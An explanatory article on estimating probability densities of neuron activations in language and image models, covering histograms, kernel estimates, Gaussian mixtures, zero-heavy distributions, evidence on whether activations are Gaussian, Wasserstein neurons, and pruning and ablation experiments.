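# Density estimation for neuron activations in interpretability

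## Activations as data, and the main ways to estimate a density

Density estimation means inferring a probability distribution from a finite sample of numerical data. In interpretability, the study of how trained neural networks work internally, the data are activations, the numbers that each layer of a network computes as it turns an input into an output. Researchers collect activations over many inputs and fit density models to them to learn whether a unit has one typical value or several, and whether inputs that share a meaning also produce activations in the same range.

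### From a network to a table of numbers

To make an activation dataset, a researcher picks a layer, runs a corpus through the network and stores the layer's outputs. A language model processes text as tokens (words or fragments of words), and each token yields one vector, so the dataset is a table with N rows, one per token, and d columns, one per coordinate. A million tokens from a layer with 4,096 coordinates take up about 8 gigabytes at two bytes per value.

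Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues (2023) built such tables in *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* for seven Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They recorded activations immediately after the nonlinearity in the MLP layers, the blocks of a transformer that process each token position separately. The recording location matters because the nonlinearity acts on each neuron separately, which makes individual neurons natural units to study. The residual stream, the running vector that all layers read from and add to, has no such step, and Gurnee and colleagues see little reason for meaningful directions to line up with its coordinates. Rotating that whole space would preserve the shape of the cloud of points but change the distribution of every coordinate.

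The corpus matters as much, because the distribution depends on both the network and the text. Averaging activations also changes the distribution. When Gurnee and colleagues looked for neurons that detect a language, they first averaged each neuron's activations over a whole sequence, and they note that such an average cannot distinguish a neuron for French from a neuron for French nouns. Averages over many tokens also tend to look more Gaussian than the individual token values. The theory of density estimation assumes independent samples, but neighbouring tokens in a document resemble each other, so a million tokens carry less information than a million independent samples would.

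### Marginal, joint and concept-conditioned densities

The marginal density is the distribution of one column of the table taken alone. The joint density is the distribution of whole rows, including how the columns vary together. A concept-conditioned density uses only the rows with a given label, such as those for tokens from French text.

An invented example shows how far marginal and joint densities can differ. Suppose a corpus is half French and half computer code, and we record two coordinates of a residual stream. On French tokens, the pair follows a two-dimensional Gaussian with zero means, unit variances and a correlation of 0.9. On code tokens, only the correlation changes, to −0.9. Each coordinate's marginal is exactly a standard Gaussian on French, on code and on the whole corpus, but the joint density over the whole corpus is shaped like an X. It is about 0.056 at (1.5, 1.5),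 on one arm of the X, and about 20,000 times lower at (2.12, 0), which is equally far from the centre but between the arms.

Plotting the coordinates one at a time would not reveal this structure, and neither would the overall correlation, which is zero. The two coordinates together separate French from code fairly well, although neither does alone. Guessing "French" when their signs agree and "code" when they differ is correct for 86% of tokens.

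Gurnee and colleagues found real neurons for which a single column of activations is enough to distinguish French text, because the histogram on French tokens lies well apart from the histogram on all other tokens. When they fixed such a neuron at zero, the loss on French sequences rose by an average of 8% in the 70-million-parameter model, but by only 0.2% in the 6.9-billion-parameter model. So two neurons can both separate a concept cleanly yet differ greatly in how much their networks depend on them.

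### Gaussians, histograms and kernels

A parametric estimator assumes a family of curves and finds the member that suits the data best. The commonest choice is the Gaussian, which for a single coordinate is

p(x) = (1 / √(2πσ²)) · exp(−(x − μ)² / 2σ²).

Maximum likelihood means choosing the μ and σ² that give the observed data the highest probability density. These are the sample mean and sample variance, or in several dimensions the sample mean vector and covariance matrix, so no search is needed (Bishop, 2003, lecture slides). For a layer with 4,096 coordinates, the covariance matrix has about 8.4 million free entries, which can be estimated with enough tokens.

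If the true density is outside the chosen parametric family, more data will not correct the fit. Suppose half of a neuron's activations come from a Gaussian with mean 1 and half from a Gaussian with mean 5, both with standard deviation 1. A single Gaussian fitted to all of them has mean 3 and variance 5, so it peaks at 3, where the true density has a local minimum between its two modes.

Non-parametric estimators assume only that the density is reasonably smooth. The histogram cuts the axis into bins of width h, and its estimate inside a bin is

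p̂(x) = (share of the data in the bin) / h.

In a histogram, wide bins blur the shape, and narrow bins hold so few points that chance determines their heights. *Models of Computational Profiles to Study the Likelihood of DNN Metamorphic Test* (Merlo, Marhaba and colleagues, 2021) used histograms for the neurons of an image classifier because statistical tests had ruled out Gaussian activations. It set the bin width to one standard deviation. That may be adequate for the paper's aim of scoring how unusual an input is, but it is too coarse for counting modes. The means of two equally large groups are never more than two standard deviations apart. With bins this wide, whether a dip appears between the groups depends on where the bin edges fall.

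A kernel density estimate (KDE) has no bin edges. It places a small bump on each data point and averages the bumps:

p̂(x) = (1 / (N·h)) · Σᵢ K((x − xᵢ) / h).

Here K is the kernel, usually a standard Gaussian curve, and h is the bandwidth, which sets the width of each bump. The estimate depends heavily on h and only slightly on K.

If the bandwidth h is too large, a KDE merges the two-mode neuron's peaks into one. With a Gaussian kernel, the KDE averaged over many samples equals the true density blurred by a Gaussian of standard deviation h, which widens both modes. Two equally weighted Gaussians of the same width produce two peaks only if their centres are more than two standard deviations apart. For modes centred at 1 and 5, each with standard deviation 1, the second peak disappears once h reaches √3, about 1.73.

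| | Height at 1 and at 5 | Height at 3 |
|---|---|---|
| True density | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| KDE, h = 0.7 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| KDE, h = 2 | 0.11 | 0.12 |

At h = 2, the estimate has a single broad peak at an activation value that the neuron seldom takes. With h = 0.01 and a sample of 200 activations, the estimate has dozens of peaks, all due to chance in the sample. Two isolated data points produce separate peaks when they are more than 2h = 0.02 apart, and even in the densest part of this sample the typical gap is about 0.025. The estimate's height at 1 would be 0.20, give or take 0.17.

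Chen (2025), in *Lecture 6*, makes the same point with real data, the waiting times between eruptions of the Old Faithful geyser. A bandwidth of 3 gives two clear bumps, a bandwidth of 1 gives a wiggly line, and at 10 the two bumps have merged. Statisticians have several recipes for choosing h from the data. The best known is Silverman's rule of thumb,

h = 0.9 · min(σ̂, IQR/1.34) · N^(−1/5),

in which σ̂ is the sample standard deviation and IQR the interquartile range, the width of the middle half of the data. For 200 activations of the two-mode neuron it gives about 0.7, the middle row of the table: both modes survive, but the valley looks much shallower than it is. Another recipe, leave-one-out cross-validation, leaves out one point at a time, estimates the squared error of the curve for each candidate h, and keeps the h with the smallest estimate. Carnegie Mellon University's *Density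 Estimation*, a set of course notes, applies it to 1,000 draws from a density with five narrow spikes on a broad base. Cross-validation picks 0.05, and the resulting curve is a reasonable likeness of the truth. A tenth of that bandwidth undersmooths badly and ten times as much oversmooths. The notes add a warning against judging by looks, since a wiggly curve can still be the one with the lowest error.

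More flexible estimators need more data. The squared error of a correctly specified parametric fit falls as 1/N, that of a KDE as N^(−4/5) and that of a histogram as N^(−2/3), with the best choice of h at each N. Cutting the squared error to a tenth therefore takes 10 times as many points for the parametric fit, about 18 times as many for the KDE and about 32 times as many for the histogram. With millions of tokens available, none of these requirements is prohibitive for a single neuron.

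### Why kernels fail in many dimensions

To extend the KDE to d-dimensional vectors, we replace the factor h in the denominator with hᵈ and use a d-dimensional bump for K. The squared error falls as N^(−4/(4+d)), which is slower for larger d. The notes from Carnegie Mellon University show that no other estimator can achieve a faster rate for densities of the same smoothness.

The textbook chapter *The curse of dimensionality* converts the rate into sample sizes. Ignoring constants, one needs 100^((4+d)/5) points in d dimensions to match the accuracy of 100 points in one dimension. That is 251 points in two dimensions, 631 in three, 10,000 in six and 63,096 in eight. The same formula gives about 400,000 points in ten dimensions, and a number with more than 200 digits for a layer with 512 coordinates, which is small by the standards of language models.

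Kernel density estimates work poorly in many dimensions because the estimate at a given point relies on nearby data, and there is almost none. If data is spread evenly, an interval covering half of one axis contains half the points, but a box covering half of each of ten axes contains only about one point in a thousand. To catch enough points, the box has to be so large that it includes distant ones, and the estimate then blurs local detail.

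The Carnegie Mellon notes call precise estimation in high dimension "hopeless" and recommend a less ambitious goal, such as finding the regions where most of the probability lies. One option is to fix h and estimate the blurred density instead of the true one. The error in estimating the blurred density shrinks quickly in any dimension, although nobody has a good rule for choosing h. Another option is to treat the coordinates as independent and multiply their marginal densities. Merlo and colleagues did this for the last layer before their classifier's output, separately for each class of image. This replaces one high-dimensional estimate with many easy one-dimensional ones, but it loses any dependence between coordinates. In the French-and-code example, it would give the two kinds of text identical densities.

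Researchers who want the joint density of a whole layer therefore return to stronger assumptions. Some model it as a mixture of simple distributions. Others learn its shape by training a diffusion model, a network that generates new samples by removing noise step by step.

### Gaussian mixtures

A Gaussian mixture model (GMM) lies between the single Gaussian and the KDE. It writes the density as a weighted sum of K Gaussians:

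p(x) = Σₖ πₖ · N(x | μₖ, Σₖ).

N(x | μₖ, Σₖ) is the Gaussian density with mean μₖ and covariance matrix Σₖ. The Σ at the front of the formula is a sum, and K is now the number of components, not the kernel. The weights πₖ are positive and add up to 1. One can generate data from the mixture by picking component k with probability πₖ and then drawing a point from that component's Gaussian. The X-shaped density of French and code is such a mixture, with K = 2 and equal weights.

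Given a data point, one can ask which component it came from. Bayes' rule supplies the answer, which statisticians call the responsibility of component k for x:

rₖ(x) = πₖ · N(x | μₖ, Σₖ) / Σⱼ πⱼ · N(x | μⱼ, Σⱼ).

The numerator multiplies how common the component is by how well it accounts for the point, and the denominator makes the responsibilities add up to 1. Suppose the neuron with groups around 1 and 5 has only a tenth of its activations in the upper group. At an activation of 3, halfway between the centres, the two Gaussians have the same density, so the upper component's responsibility equals its weight, 0.10. At 4, it is 0.86. Researchers usually fit the weights, means and covariances with the EM algorithm, which alternates between computing responsibilities and re-estimating the components.

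The mixture formula doesn't justify treating the components as things the network represents. Two components with close centres can add up to a density with a single peak. A mixture also needs several Gaussians to approximate one skewed bump, and skewed bumps are common among activations. The researcher also chooses K, the number of components.

### The pile of zeros

Many activations are exactly zero. A ReLU unit, long standard in image networks, outputs its input when that is positive and zero otherwise. If its inputs follow a Gaussian centred on zero, half of its outputs are zero. Sparse autoencoders, which are networks trained to rewrite an activation vector as a sum of a few directions, called features, from a large learned dictionary, produce many more zeros. Only a few features are used for each input, so each feature's activation is zero on nearly every input.

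A point mass is a single value that has positive probability, and no continuous density can represent one. An ordinary density assigns probability to intervals, and the probability it gives an interval around zero approaches zero as the interval shrinks. Here that probability has to stay at one half, so the curve would need to be infinitely high at zero.

The zeros cause different problems for different estimators. If half the values are zero, a KDE has a spike there of height 0.2/h, which depends on the bandwidth h and is not a property of the unit. Half of the spike lies below zero, so a quarter of the total probability falls on values that a ReLU cannot output. Automatic methods for choosing the bandwidth can also set it to zero. Cross-validation does this when the data contain ties, according to the Carnegie Mellon notes, and Silverman's rule does it once more than three quarters of the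 values are zero, because the interquartile range is then zero. A mixture model can shrink one component onto the zeros until its variance vanishes and the likelihood grows without limit.

The clean solution is to describe the probability of a zero separately from the density of the positive values. The activation frequency of a sparse autoencoder feature is the share of inputs on which it is not zero. Software often labels this number "activation density", although it is a proportion, not a probability density. Estimating the density of the positive values still requires care at its left edge. *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances* (Chen, 2017) notes that where a density stops abruptly, the bias of a KDE shrinks only in proportion to the bandwidth h, compared with h² elsewhere. Kernels designed for boundaries reduce this problem.

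Not every network has exact zeros. The Pythia models use GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU that maps all negative inputs to between about −0.17 and 0. This creates a narrow spike near zero, which a density can represent in principle but an estimator with a single bandwidth fits poorly. Rounding also creates ties. The common 16-bit format bfloat16 has only 128 distinct values between 1 and 2, so a million stored activations are bound to include repeats.

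### Neurons with several meanings

Much of the interest in the shape of these distributions comes from polysemantic neurons, which respond to several apparently unrelated concepts. Researchers explain them by superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, so some neurons must respond to more than one. Gurnee and colleagues describe a neuron in the 70-million-parameter Pythia model that responds to "prime factors", "International Coven" and many other unrelated phrases.

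The usual way to interpret a neuron, reading the inputs that activate it most strongly, would be misleading for this neuron. Across 10 billion tokens, 16 of its 20 strongest activations fell on the same fragment of German words beginning with "Schönhe". A density covers the whole range of values, including the middle, where the other phrases are. Researchers hope that each concept has its own mode or interval there, so that they could count a neuron's meanings by counting modes and tell from the value alone which meaning is present. They might also change the model's behaviour by moving the activation from one interval to another.

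The same study also gives reason for doubt. Three neurons in one early layer all respond to the phrase "social security", and on each of them, activations for the phrase tend to be much higher than those for either word in other contexts. The phrase has a typical activation range on each neuron, but unrelated text also produces activations in that range, and sometimes higher ones. The sum of the three activations separates the phrase from nearly all other text, so the joint density of the three neurons contains the information needed to distinguish it.

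Histograms are even harder to interpret for rare concepts. Gurnee and colleagues found a neuron that identifies the titles of scientific papers with an F1 score (a combined measure of misses and false alarms) above 0.95, and its histograms for titles and for other tokens look distinct. But each histogram has a total area of 1, so it doesn't show how common its concept is. In raw counts, titles account for less than half of the neuron's activations, and the rest are section headings.

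The same arithmetic limits what a marginal density can show. Suppose a neuron's background activity is a standard Gaussian, and one token in 10,000 carries a concept whose activations form a bump of the same width. The bump's peak rises above the background only if the bump is centred more than about 4.3 standard deviations from the background's mean. If it is closer, the marginal still looks like a single Gaussian.

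## Are single activations in language models Gaussian?

A Gaussian is the easiest density to fit to an activation, but researchers have disagreed since 2023 about how well it suits the activations of language models. They disagree partly because some of their histograms pool every coordinate of a layer, while others show one neuron at a time.

### The first histograms

The dispute began in January 2023, when two researchers posted histograms of activations from GPT2-medium, an OpenAI language model, on an online forum. They plotted residual-stream values after the attention blocks of layers 0 and 10 and judged them nearly Gaussian apart from a few extreme outliers. They argued that each value is a sum of many weakly related terms, and that such sums tend towards a Gaussian by the central limit theorem.

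The analysis was informal. Each histogram pooled all the coordinates over a sequence of tokens, and the researchers assessed the fit by eye, without a test. Several commenters disagreed with the verdict. One fitted curves to the published plots and found that exponential decay matched some of them where a Gaussian did not. Another had seen heavy tails in earlier work and suggested the logistic distribution, whose density is

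p(x) = e^(−(x−μ)/s) / (s · (1 + e^(−(x−μ)/s))²).

Near its centre μ, this curve looks like a Gaussian. Far from the centre, it decays exponentially with distance, at a rate set by the scale s, whereas a Gaussian decays exponentially with the square of the distance. The table compares both with the Laplace distribution, which decays exponentially on both sides of a sharp peak. All three have mean 0 and variance 1.

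| | Within 2 standard deviations | Beyond 4 standard deviations, per million values | Kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian | 95.4% | 63 | 3 |
| Logistic | 94.8% | about 1,400 | 4.2 |
| Laplace | 94.1% | about 3,500 | 6 |

The Gaussian and the logistic are hard to tell apart on an ordinary histogram because they differ where the bars are too short to see. A logarithmic vertical axis makes the difference visible, because it turns the Gaussian into a parabola and the sides of the logistic into nearly straight lines.

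Commenters also disagreed about whether the plots could show a mixture of a few Gaussians. One thought they clearly did not, and another replied that they might, since components with similar means add up to a single peak. Student's t-distribution, a bell curve with heavy tails, is a mixture of infinitely many Gaussians that share a mean and differ in variance.

Pooling a layer's coordinates can mix Gaussians with different variances. Suppose every coordinate is Gaussian with mean zero, but half have a standard deviation of 1 and half have a standard deviation of 2. The pooled values then have a kurtosis of 4.08, close to the logistic distribution's 4.2. So heavy tails in a pooled histogram don't show that any single coordinate has them.

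### Fitting other families

A later analysis on the same forum used fitted curves instead of inspection by eye. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a language model from Anthropic, wrote 200 sentences for each combination of ten subjects and twelve attributes, such as a tone or a language, for a total of 24,000. The author ran these sentences through three GPT-2 models (small, medium and large) and three Pythia models (160 million, 410 million and 1 billion parameters).

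For each layer and each combination, the author pooled the residual-stream values and fitted several distributions to them, including the logistic, two of its relatives (the generalised logistic and the hyperbolic secant), Student's t, and the generalised normal, which has the Gaussian as a special case. If sentences average 15 tokens, each fit for GPT2-small uses about 2.3 million values.

In the Pythia models, the logistic distribution and its relatives fit best in 85% of cases. A t-distribution with 2 to 3.7 degrees of freedom, whose tails are heavy enough to make its kurtosis infinite, fit best in another 7.4%. In the GPT-2 models, the t-distribution fit best in 37% of cases and the logistic family in most of the rest.

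These percentages show how often each family ranked first. They don't measure how well the top-ranked family fits, and a family with an extra shape parameter can follow the data more closely than one without. Still, the generalised normal, which includes the Gaussian, and one other family together ranked first in only 4.7% of the Pythia fits, which is better evidence than a judgement by eye.

The author also plotted a kernel density estimate of each pooled sample and ran a peak-finding program on it, with settings adjusted by hand to favor missing real peaks over reporting false ones. Small extra peaks appeared on both sides of the main one and were clearest for sentences in Japanese. In the last layer of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, the whole distribution had two nearly symmetrical peaks. The author found no isolated outliers like those in the 2023 plots and suggested that the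 earlier researchers had seen these small side peaks.

Pooling could also explain the side modes more simply. If one of GPT2-small's 768 coordinates takes values clustered far from zero, those values form a bump containing 1/768, or 0.13%, of the pooled values. The bump would then be the ordinary range of one coordinate rather than a second state that coordinates generally switch into. Plotting the coordinates separately would show whether this is right, but the author treated every value in a layer as an independent draw and ignored which coordinate it came from.

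### Outlier coordinates

The 2023 analysis had already found two coordinates of this kind among the first 64 in GPT2-small. One was strongly positive and the other strongly negative, and both kept their extreme values across tokens and layers.

*Rethinking the Outlier Distribution in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a related phenomenon, "massive activations", first appears in the feed-forward block of the first layer in all the models it examined. Residual connections carry these values forward, and they make up most of the massive activations in the middle layers. After removing the carried-over part from Llama 13B, the paper still found large values in layers 4 and 39, on the same coordinate and token but with opposite signs. A late layer may therefore cancel what an early one added.

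This explains why the outliers persist but not what they are for. The forum researchers considered whether the outliers play a normalising role or are unused scratch space. They also reported that setting the outliers to zero changes the loss considerably, and a commenter pointed out that this counts against the scratch-space idea.

Outlier coordinates can dominate the statistics of a layer. If 767 coordinates are standard Gaussians and one is always 30, their pooled values have a kurtosis of about 224, although no single coordinate has heavy tails. The kurtosis of a whole layer may therefore describe one coordinate and give almost no information about the others.

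### Measurements on newer models

Most recent measurements come from research on compression, where engineers need to know the range of activations before storing them with fewer bits. *Expected Attention* (2025) describes the hidden states entering the MLP layers as unimodal and roughly Gaussian, with a few heavy-tailed outliers. It cites an earlier finding that hidden states look Gaussian before the attention and MLP layers but closer to Laplacian inside them. *DartQuant* (2025) reports a symmetric distribution with high kurtosis in Llama-2 and Llama-3 models of 7 to 70 billion parameters, and models it as a Laplacian.

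*RDQ* (2026) applied the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which measures the largest gap between the cumulative distribution of the data and that of a Gaussian, to the residual stream of Llama-3-8B. According to *RDQ*, 27 of the 32 layers fail, and one of them is bimodal. This count is inconsistent with the paper's list of six passing layers, which would leave 26. A larger problem is that the result depends on sample size. The largest gap between a logistic and a Gaussian of the same variance is about 0.023, and the test needs roughly 3,600 independent values to reliably detect a gap of that size at the 5% level. With fewer values, a layer whose activations exactly follow a logistic distribution could often pass.

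Apart from the bimodal layer, the distributions described here are more alike than their labels suggest, with a single central peak and more extreme values than a Gaussian would produce. *Expected Attention* calls the extreme values outliers and keeps the Gaussian for the rest, while *DartQuant* chooses a curve with heavier tails. The excess remains even when the text is restricted to a single class. *Neurons Speak in Ranges* (2025) reports kurtoses of 3.7 and 3.9 for GPT-2 within the classes of two datasets. The choice of curve may make little difference when estimating an average, but it matters a great deal when deciding whether an activation is abnormally large, as the table's column for values beyond four standard deviations shows.

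### Predicting a text's subject from pooled values

The author of the forum fits went on to ask whether the pooled distributions carry information about the text. The data were the same sentences and the same six models, with 80% of the sentences for training and 20% for testing. For each combination c of subject and attribute, and for each layer ℓ, the author fitted a kernel density estimate p̂ to all the residual-stream values of the training sentences. A test sentence then received the score

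score(c) = Σ over layers ℓ, Σ over values x, log(p̂(x | c, ℓ) + ε),

where ε is a small constant that keeps the logarithm finite. The combination with the highest score was the prediction. If it had the right subject but the wrong attribute, the author still counted the subject as correct.

The method discards nearly everything an interpretability researcher would normally use. Shuffling the coordinates of every activation vector would leave the scores unchanged. It still recovered some information. Many subjects had F1 scores between 0.2 and 0.35, compared with about 0.10 for random guessing among ten equally common subjects. Guessing gives about 0.08 for the attributes, of which Japanese scored very high, and Spanish and text in capitals scored moderately high.

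In a second version, the author used only values in the side modes of the tails, often tens out of many hundreds per layer. This raised the average F1 by 0.03 for subjects and 0.06 for attributes in four of the six models. It failed almost completely in the two smaller Pythia models, and the author had no explanation.

The author took these results as a hint of "magnitude coding", in which extreme values carry meaning regardless of their position in the vector. But tokenization could also explain some of the differences, because these models break Japanese text into very different tokens from English text, and that alone could shift the sizes of the activations. Some combinations also drew wrong predictions from many others, which inflates their apparent success. The author compared the two versions only with each other, and not with a classifier that keeps the coordinates separate or one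 that counts words. The results show that pooled values differ between kinds of text, but not that the network uses the pooled distribution for anything.

### One neuron at a time

Computing statistics for each neuron separately avoids the problems of pooling. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) measured the mean, skew and kurtosis of every MLP neuron's pre-activation (the input to its nonlinearity) over 100 million tokens. They did this for a GPT2-small, a GPT2-medium and a 160-million-parameter Pythia model.

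They wanted to find neurons that recur when the same architecture is trained again from a different random start. For each neuron, they found the most correlated neuron in each of four other training runs and averaged the four correlations. They then subtracted a baseline computed from randomly rotated layers and called the neuron universal if the result exceeded 0.5. In GPT2-medium, 1,253 of 98,304 neurons qualified.

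The universal neurons had very high skew and kurtosis. Their pre-activations are usually negative and occasionally very positive, as one would expect of a neuron that detects a single rare property of the text. The other neurons, about 99% of those in GPT2-medium, usually had a skew near 0 and a kurtosis near 3.

Most MLP neurons in these models match a Gaussian in skew and kurtosis, which strongly supports the original forum claim, although at a different place in the network. This does not show that their activations are Gaussian, because a very different distribution can match on both. For example, a variable that is 0 with probability 2/3, and √3 or −√3 with probability 1/6 each, has the mean 0, variance 1, skew 0 and kurtosis 3 of a standard Gaussian, but takes only three values.

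### Measuring the distance from a Gaussian

A measure that uses the whole distribution avoids this blind spot. In *Wasserstein Distances, Neuronal Entanglement, and Sparsity*, Sawmya, Kong and colleagues (2025) scored each neuron by the Wasserstein distance between its output distribution and a Gaussian. This is roughly the average distance probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. A neuron's output here is the dot product of the input vector and one row of an MLP weight matrix, before any nonlinearity.

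They first rescaled each neuron's outputs to mean 0 and variance 1, so that only the shape counted. In one dimension, the distance is then the average gap between the two quantile functions:

W₁ = ∫₀¹ |F⁻¹(u) − Φ⁻¹(u)| du.

F⁻¹(u) is the value below which a fraction u of the neuron's outputs fall, and Φ⁻¹(u) is the corresponding value for a standard Gaussian. To estimate the integral, one sorts the outputs and compares each with the Gaussian quantile of the same rank. This doesn't require choosing a bandwidth, bins or a number of components, and it takes little more computation than the sort.

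A variable that is +1 or −1 with equal probability has its lower half at −1 and its upper half at +1, so its distance from a standard Gaussian is the average gap between 1 and the Gaussian's absolute value. The gap averages 0.540 when that absolute value is below 1, which has probability 0.683, and 0.525 when it is above 1, which has probability 0.317. The weighted average is about 0.54.

For comparison, a logistic distribution is about 0.06 from a Gaussian, and a Laplace distribution is about 0.15 away. The neuron with two equal modes at 1 and 5, each with standard deviation 1, is about 0.20 away. Sawmya and colleagues show a randomly chosen neuron from Llama-2-7B with a distance of 0.050, slightly closer to a Gaussian than a logistic is, and an extreme one with a distance of 0.524, almost as far away as the coin flip.

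Most neurons examined in Pythia-1.4B, Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B looked reasonably Gaussian. Every MLP block also contained a small group with large Wasserstein distances from a Gaussian, called Wasserstein neurons. In Pythia-1.4B, these neurons became distinct early in training, within about 10 to 20 billion tokens.

A large distance doesn't imply several modes of similar size. Consider an idealised detector that outputs 3 on a tenth of inputs and −1/3 on the rest, so its mean is 0 and its variance is 1. Its distance is about 0.76, which is larger than the coin flip's. A neuron that cleanly detects one rare kind of input can therefore have a larger distance than one that is in each of two states half the time.

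### Removing weights from these neurons

Sawmya and colleagues tested the importance of Wasserstein neurons by sparsifying them, which means setting most of their weights to zero. In every MLP block of Llama-3-8B, they sparsified only the 3% of neurons with the largest distances. They used SparseGPT, an algorithm that picks weights to remove while trying to preserve a layer's output.

Pruning the Wasserstein neurons raised perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, much more than pruning a random 3% of neurons. It also raised perplexity more than pruning 3% chosen by the mean or variance of their outputs, or by the size of their weights. Accuracy on general reasoning and mathematics fell much further than with random neurons. Removing 95% or more of the Wasserstein neurons' weights made the model's performance collapse, but doing the same to random neurons did not.

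Sparing these neurons made pruning more harmful. In Llama-2-7B, removing 80% of the weights evenly gave a perplexity of 33.3. Keeping the top 3% of Wasserstein neurons whole, and pruning the others harder to reach the same total, raised it to 40.4, and keeping 10% whole raised it to 79.5. The neurons are sensitive to pruning, but at the same overall sparsity, the additional damage to the others outweighs the benefit of protecting them.

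The same paper tested Gaussian mixtures directly. It divided the inputs to each layer into 16 clusters and pruned a separate copy of the layer for each cluster. It then fitted mixtures of 1 to 16 Gaussians to each neuron's output distribution, choosing the number of components with the Bayesian information criterion, a score that penalises extra components. That number had almost no relation to how much a neuron benefited from the clustering (R² of at most 0.001). Of the measures tried, the Wasserstein distance predicted the benefit best. Fitting a single skewed peak can require several Gaussians, so the number of components is a poor guide to the number of distinct states.

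### Does an unusual shape show entanglement?

Sawmya and colleagues interpret the distance as a measure of entanglement. By this they mean that a neuron has to send similar inputs to very different outputs, which is not the same as polysemanticity. They measure it by "mapping difficulty":

MD = average over pairs of inputs of (output gap / median output gap) / (input gap / largest input gap).

Across neurons, mapping difficulty and Wasserstein distance correlate strongly. Some of that correlation follows from the definitions. If all pairs of inputs were equally far apart, mapping difficulty would reduce to the mean output gap divided by the median output gap, which depends only on the shape of the output distribution. This ratio is 1.18 for a Gaussian and 1.31 for a Laplace distribution. Real input gaps vary, so mapping difficulty also depends on them, but heavy-tailed outputs raise a neuron's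 score whatever its inputs are.

Kong, Ning and colleagues (2025), in *Negative Pre-activations Differentiate Syntax*, checked whether skew or kurtosis might explain the distance. In each layer of Llama 3.1 8B, they listed the top 1% of neurons by each measure. For each pair of lists, they then calculated the overlap by dividing the number of neurons on both lists by the number on at least one. Depending on the layer, distance overlapped with mapping difficulty by 0.67 to 0.83, with skew by 0.24 to 0.53, and with kurtosis by 0.08 to 0.28. So the distance doesn't simply measure skew or kurtosis. But the check can't separate entanglement from shape in general, because mapping difficulty also depends on shape.

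Their interventions are more informative. Kong and colleagues set the negative pre-activations of the top 1% of Wasserstein neurons in every layer to zero. These models use the SiLU nonlinearity, which maps negative inputs to between about −0.28 and 0, so the change raises each affected output by at most about 0.28. For comparison, they did the same to a random 1% of neurons, and to enough of the neurons closest to a Gaussian to cause the same rise in perplexity, which took 20% to 50% of each layer. The table gives accuracy on TSE, which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to the grammatical sentence in a pair. Guessing scores 50%.

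| Model | Unchanged | Top 1% by distance | Matched control | Random 1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 84.4 | 55.2 | 85.9 | 84.1 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 84.6 | 54.6 | 87.2 | 84.5 |
| Qwen3 8B Base | 84.8 | 78.6 | 82.4 | 84.7 |

In Llama and Mistral, changing the Wasserstein neurons, 1% of the total, reduced grammatical judgement on this test almost to guessing, while an equally damaging change to many ordinary neurons didn't reduce it at all. On BLiMP, a broader test of grammar, scores fell much less, from 81.2 to 77.5 in Llama. On eight tests of other abilities, Llama's error rose less when the Wasserstein neurons were changed (about 4 points) than with the matched control (about 11). Qwen fits this pattern less well, because changing the Wasserstein neurons caused the larger loss on four of those eight tests.

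The experiments show, in three model families, that an unusual distribution shape is a good way to find neurons that matter, but they don't show that the shape itself matters. Kong and colleagues selected neurons by shape and then changed their outputs. Nobody has changed the shape of a neuron's output distribution while keeping the rest of its function the same. Pruning, for instance, makes the output of these neurons more Gaussian, but it also removes the weights they compute with.

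Examples of what individual neurons do make it doubtful that a neuron's Wasserstein distance from a Gaussian measures how many meanings it has. In Pythia 1.4B, Kong and colleagues found one Wasserstein neuron that separates the word "and" from other tokens, another that singles out numerals, and a third that selects determiners such as "the". Each has a fairly coherent function. Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues likewise treated high skew and kurtosis as signs that a neuron has a single meaning. A strongly non-Gaussian neuron may therefore be specialized, while a neuron that looks Gaussian may be summing many small contributions from unrelated concepts.

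### Replacing a neuron by its most common value

The shape of a distribution also matters when researchers ablate a neuron, which means fixing its value, usually at zero or its mean, to see what the network does without it. The neuron with two equal modes at 1 and 5 has a mean of 3, which it seldom outputs. It outputs zero more often than 3, but zero is also away from both peaks.

Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama (2024), in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads*, proposed ablating a neuron by setting it to the peak of its distribution, which they estimate as the midpoint of the fullest bin in a histogram of its values. Their "neurons" are the coordinates of an attention head's output before the output matrix, where no nonlinearity has acted. Most had a roughly Gaussian or double-exponential distribution around zero, but a minority were centred elsewhere, and at least one had two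 peaks, neither at zero.

They reason that a neuron has a default value when the input contains nothing relevant to it, so fixing the neuron at that value should be the best way to remove the information it adds without pushing the network into an unfamiliar state. They tested this on two language models that predict the next token (OPT 1.3B and Mistral 7B), one that fills in masked words (RoBERTa Large) and an image classifier (ViT Base). They ablated randomly chosen neurons in steps of 10%, repeated this with three random selections, and measured accuracy on 100,000 tokens of text or 1,000 images. The table gives the percentage of correct predictions with half of the neurons fixed.

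| | OPT | Mistral | RoBERTa | ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No ablation | 55.05 | 60.05 | 73.04 | 80.32 |
| Peak | 44.54 | 51.30 | 52.55 | 47.72 |
| Mean | 42.39 | 49.71 | 51.10 | 48.65 |
| Zero | 41.77 | 48.03 | 48.69 | 48.65 |

Fixing neurons at the peak worked best in the three text models, beating the mean by one to two points. The lead was clearest in Mistral. In OPT, the result for the mean varied by 1.84 points between selections, nearly as much as the peak's lead. In ViT, the differences between the three methods were within the noise. With 90% of neurons fixed, the peak kept only a slight lead in OPT and Mistral, and in RoBERTa it fell to 6.4%, against 10.5% for the mean and 11.2% for zero.

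Pochinkov and colleagues also tried replacing activations with ones from random characters, random tokens or generated text, but these replacements did far worse in the language models. With half of the neurons replaced this way, OPT was correct on 26% to 30% of tokens and Mistral on 18% to 27%.

Small gains would be expected if most of these neurons are symmetric around zero, because the peak, the mean and zero then nearly coincide. For the few neurons with two modes, fixing the neuron at its peak gives a value it often takes, but causes a larger mean squared change than fixing it at its mean. For the example neuron, the mean squared change is 5, its variance, when it is fixed at its mean of 3. Fixing it at 1 raises this to 9, because the neuron would have been near 5 half of the time. The choice between two equally high peaks is also arbitrary, and a different bin width can reverse it.

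## Two-component Gaussian mixtures and histograms for units of image classifiers

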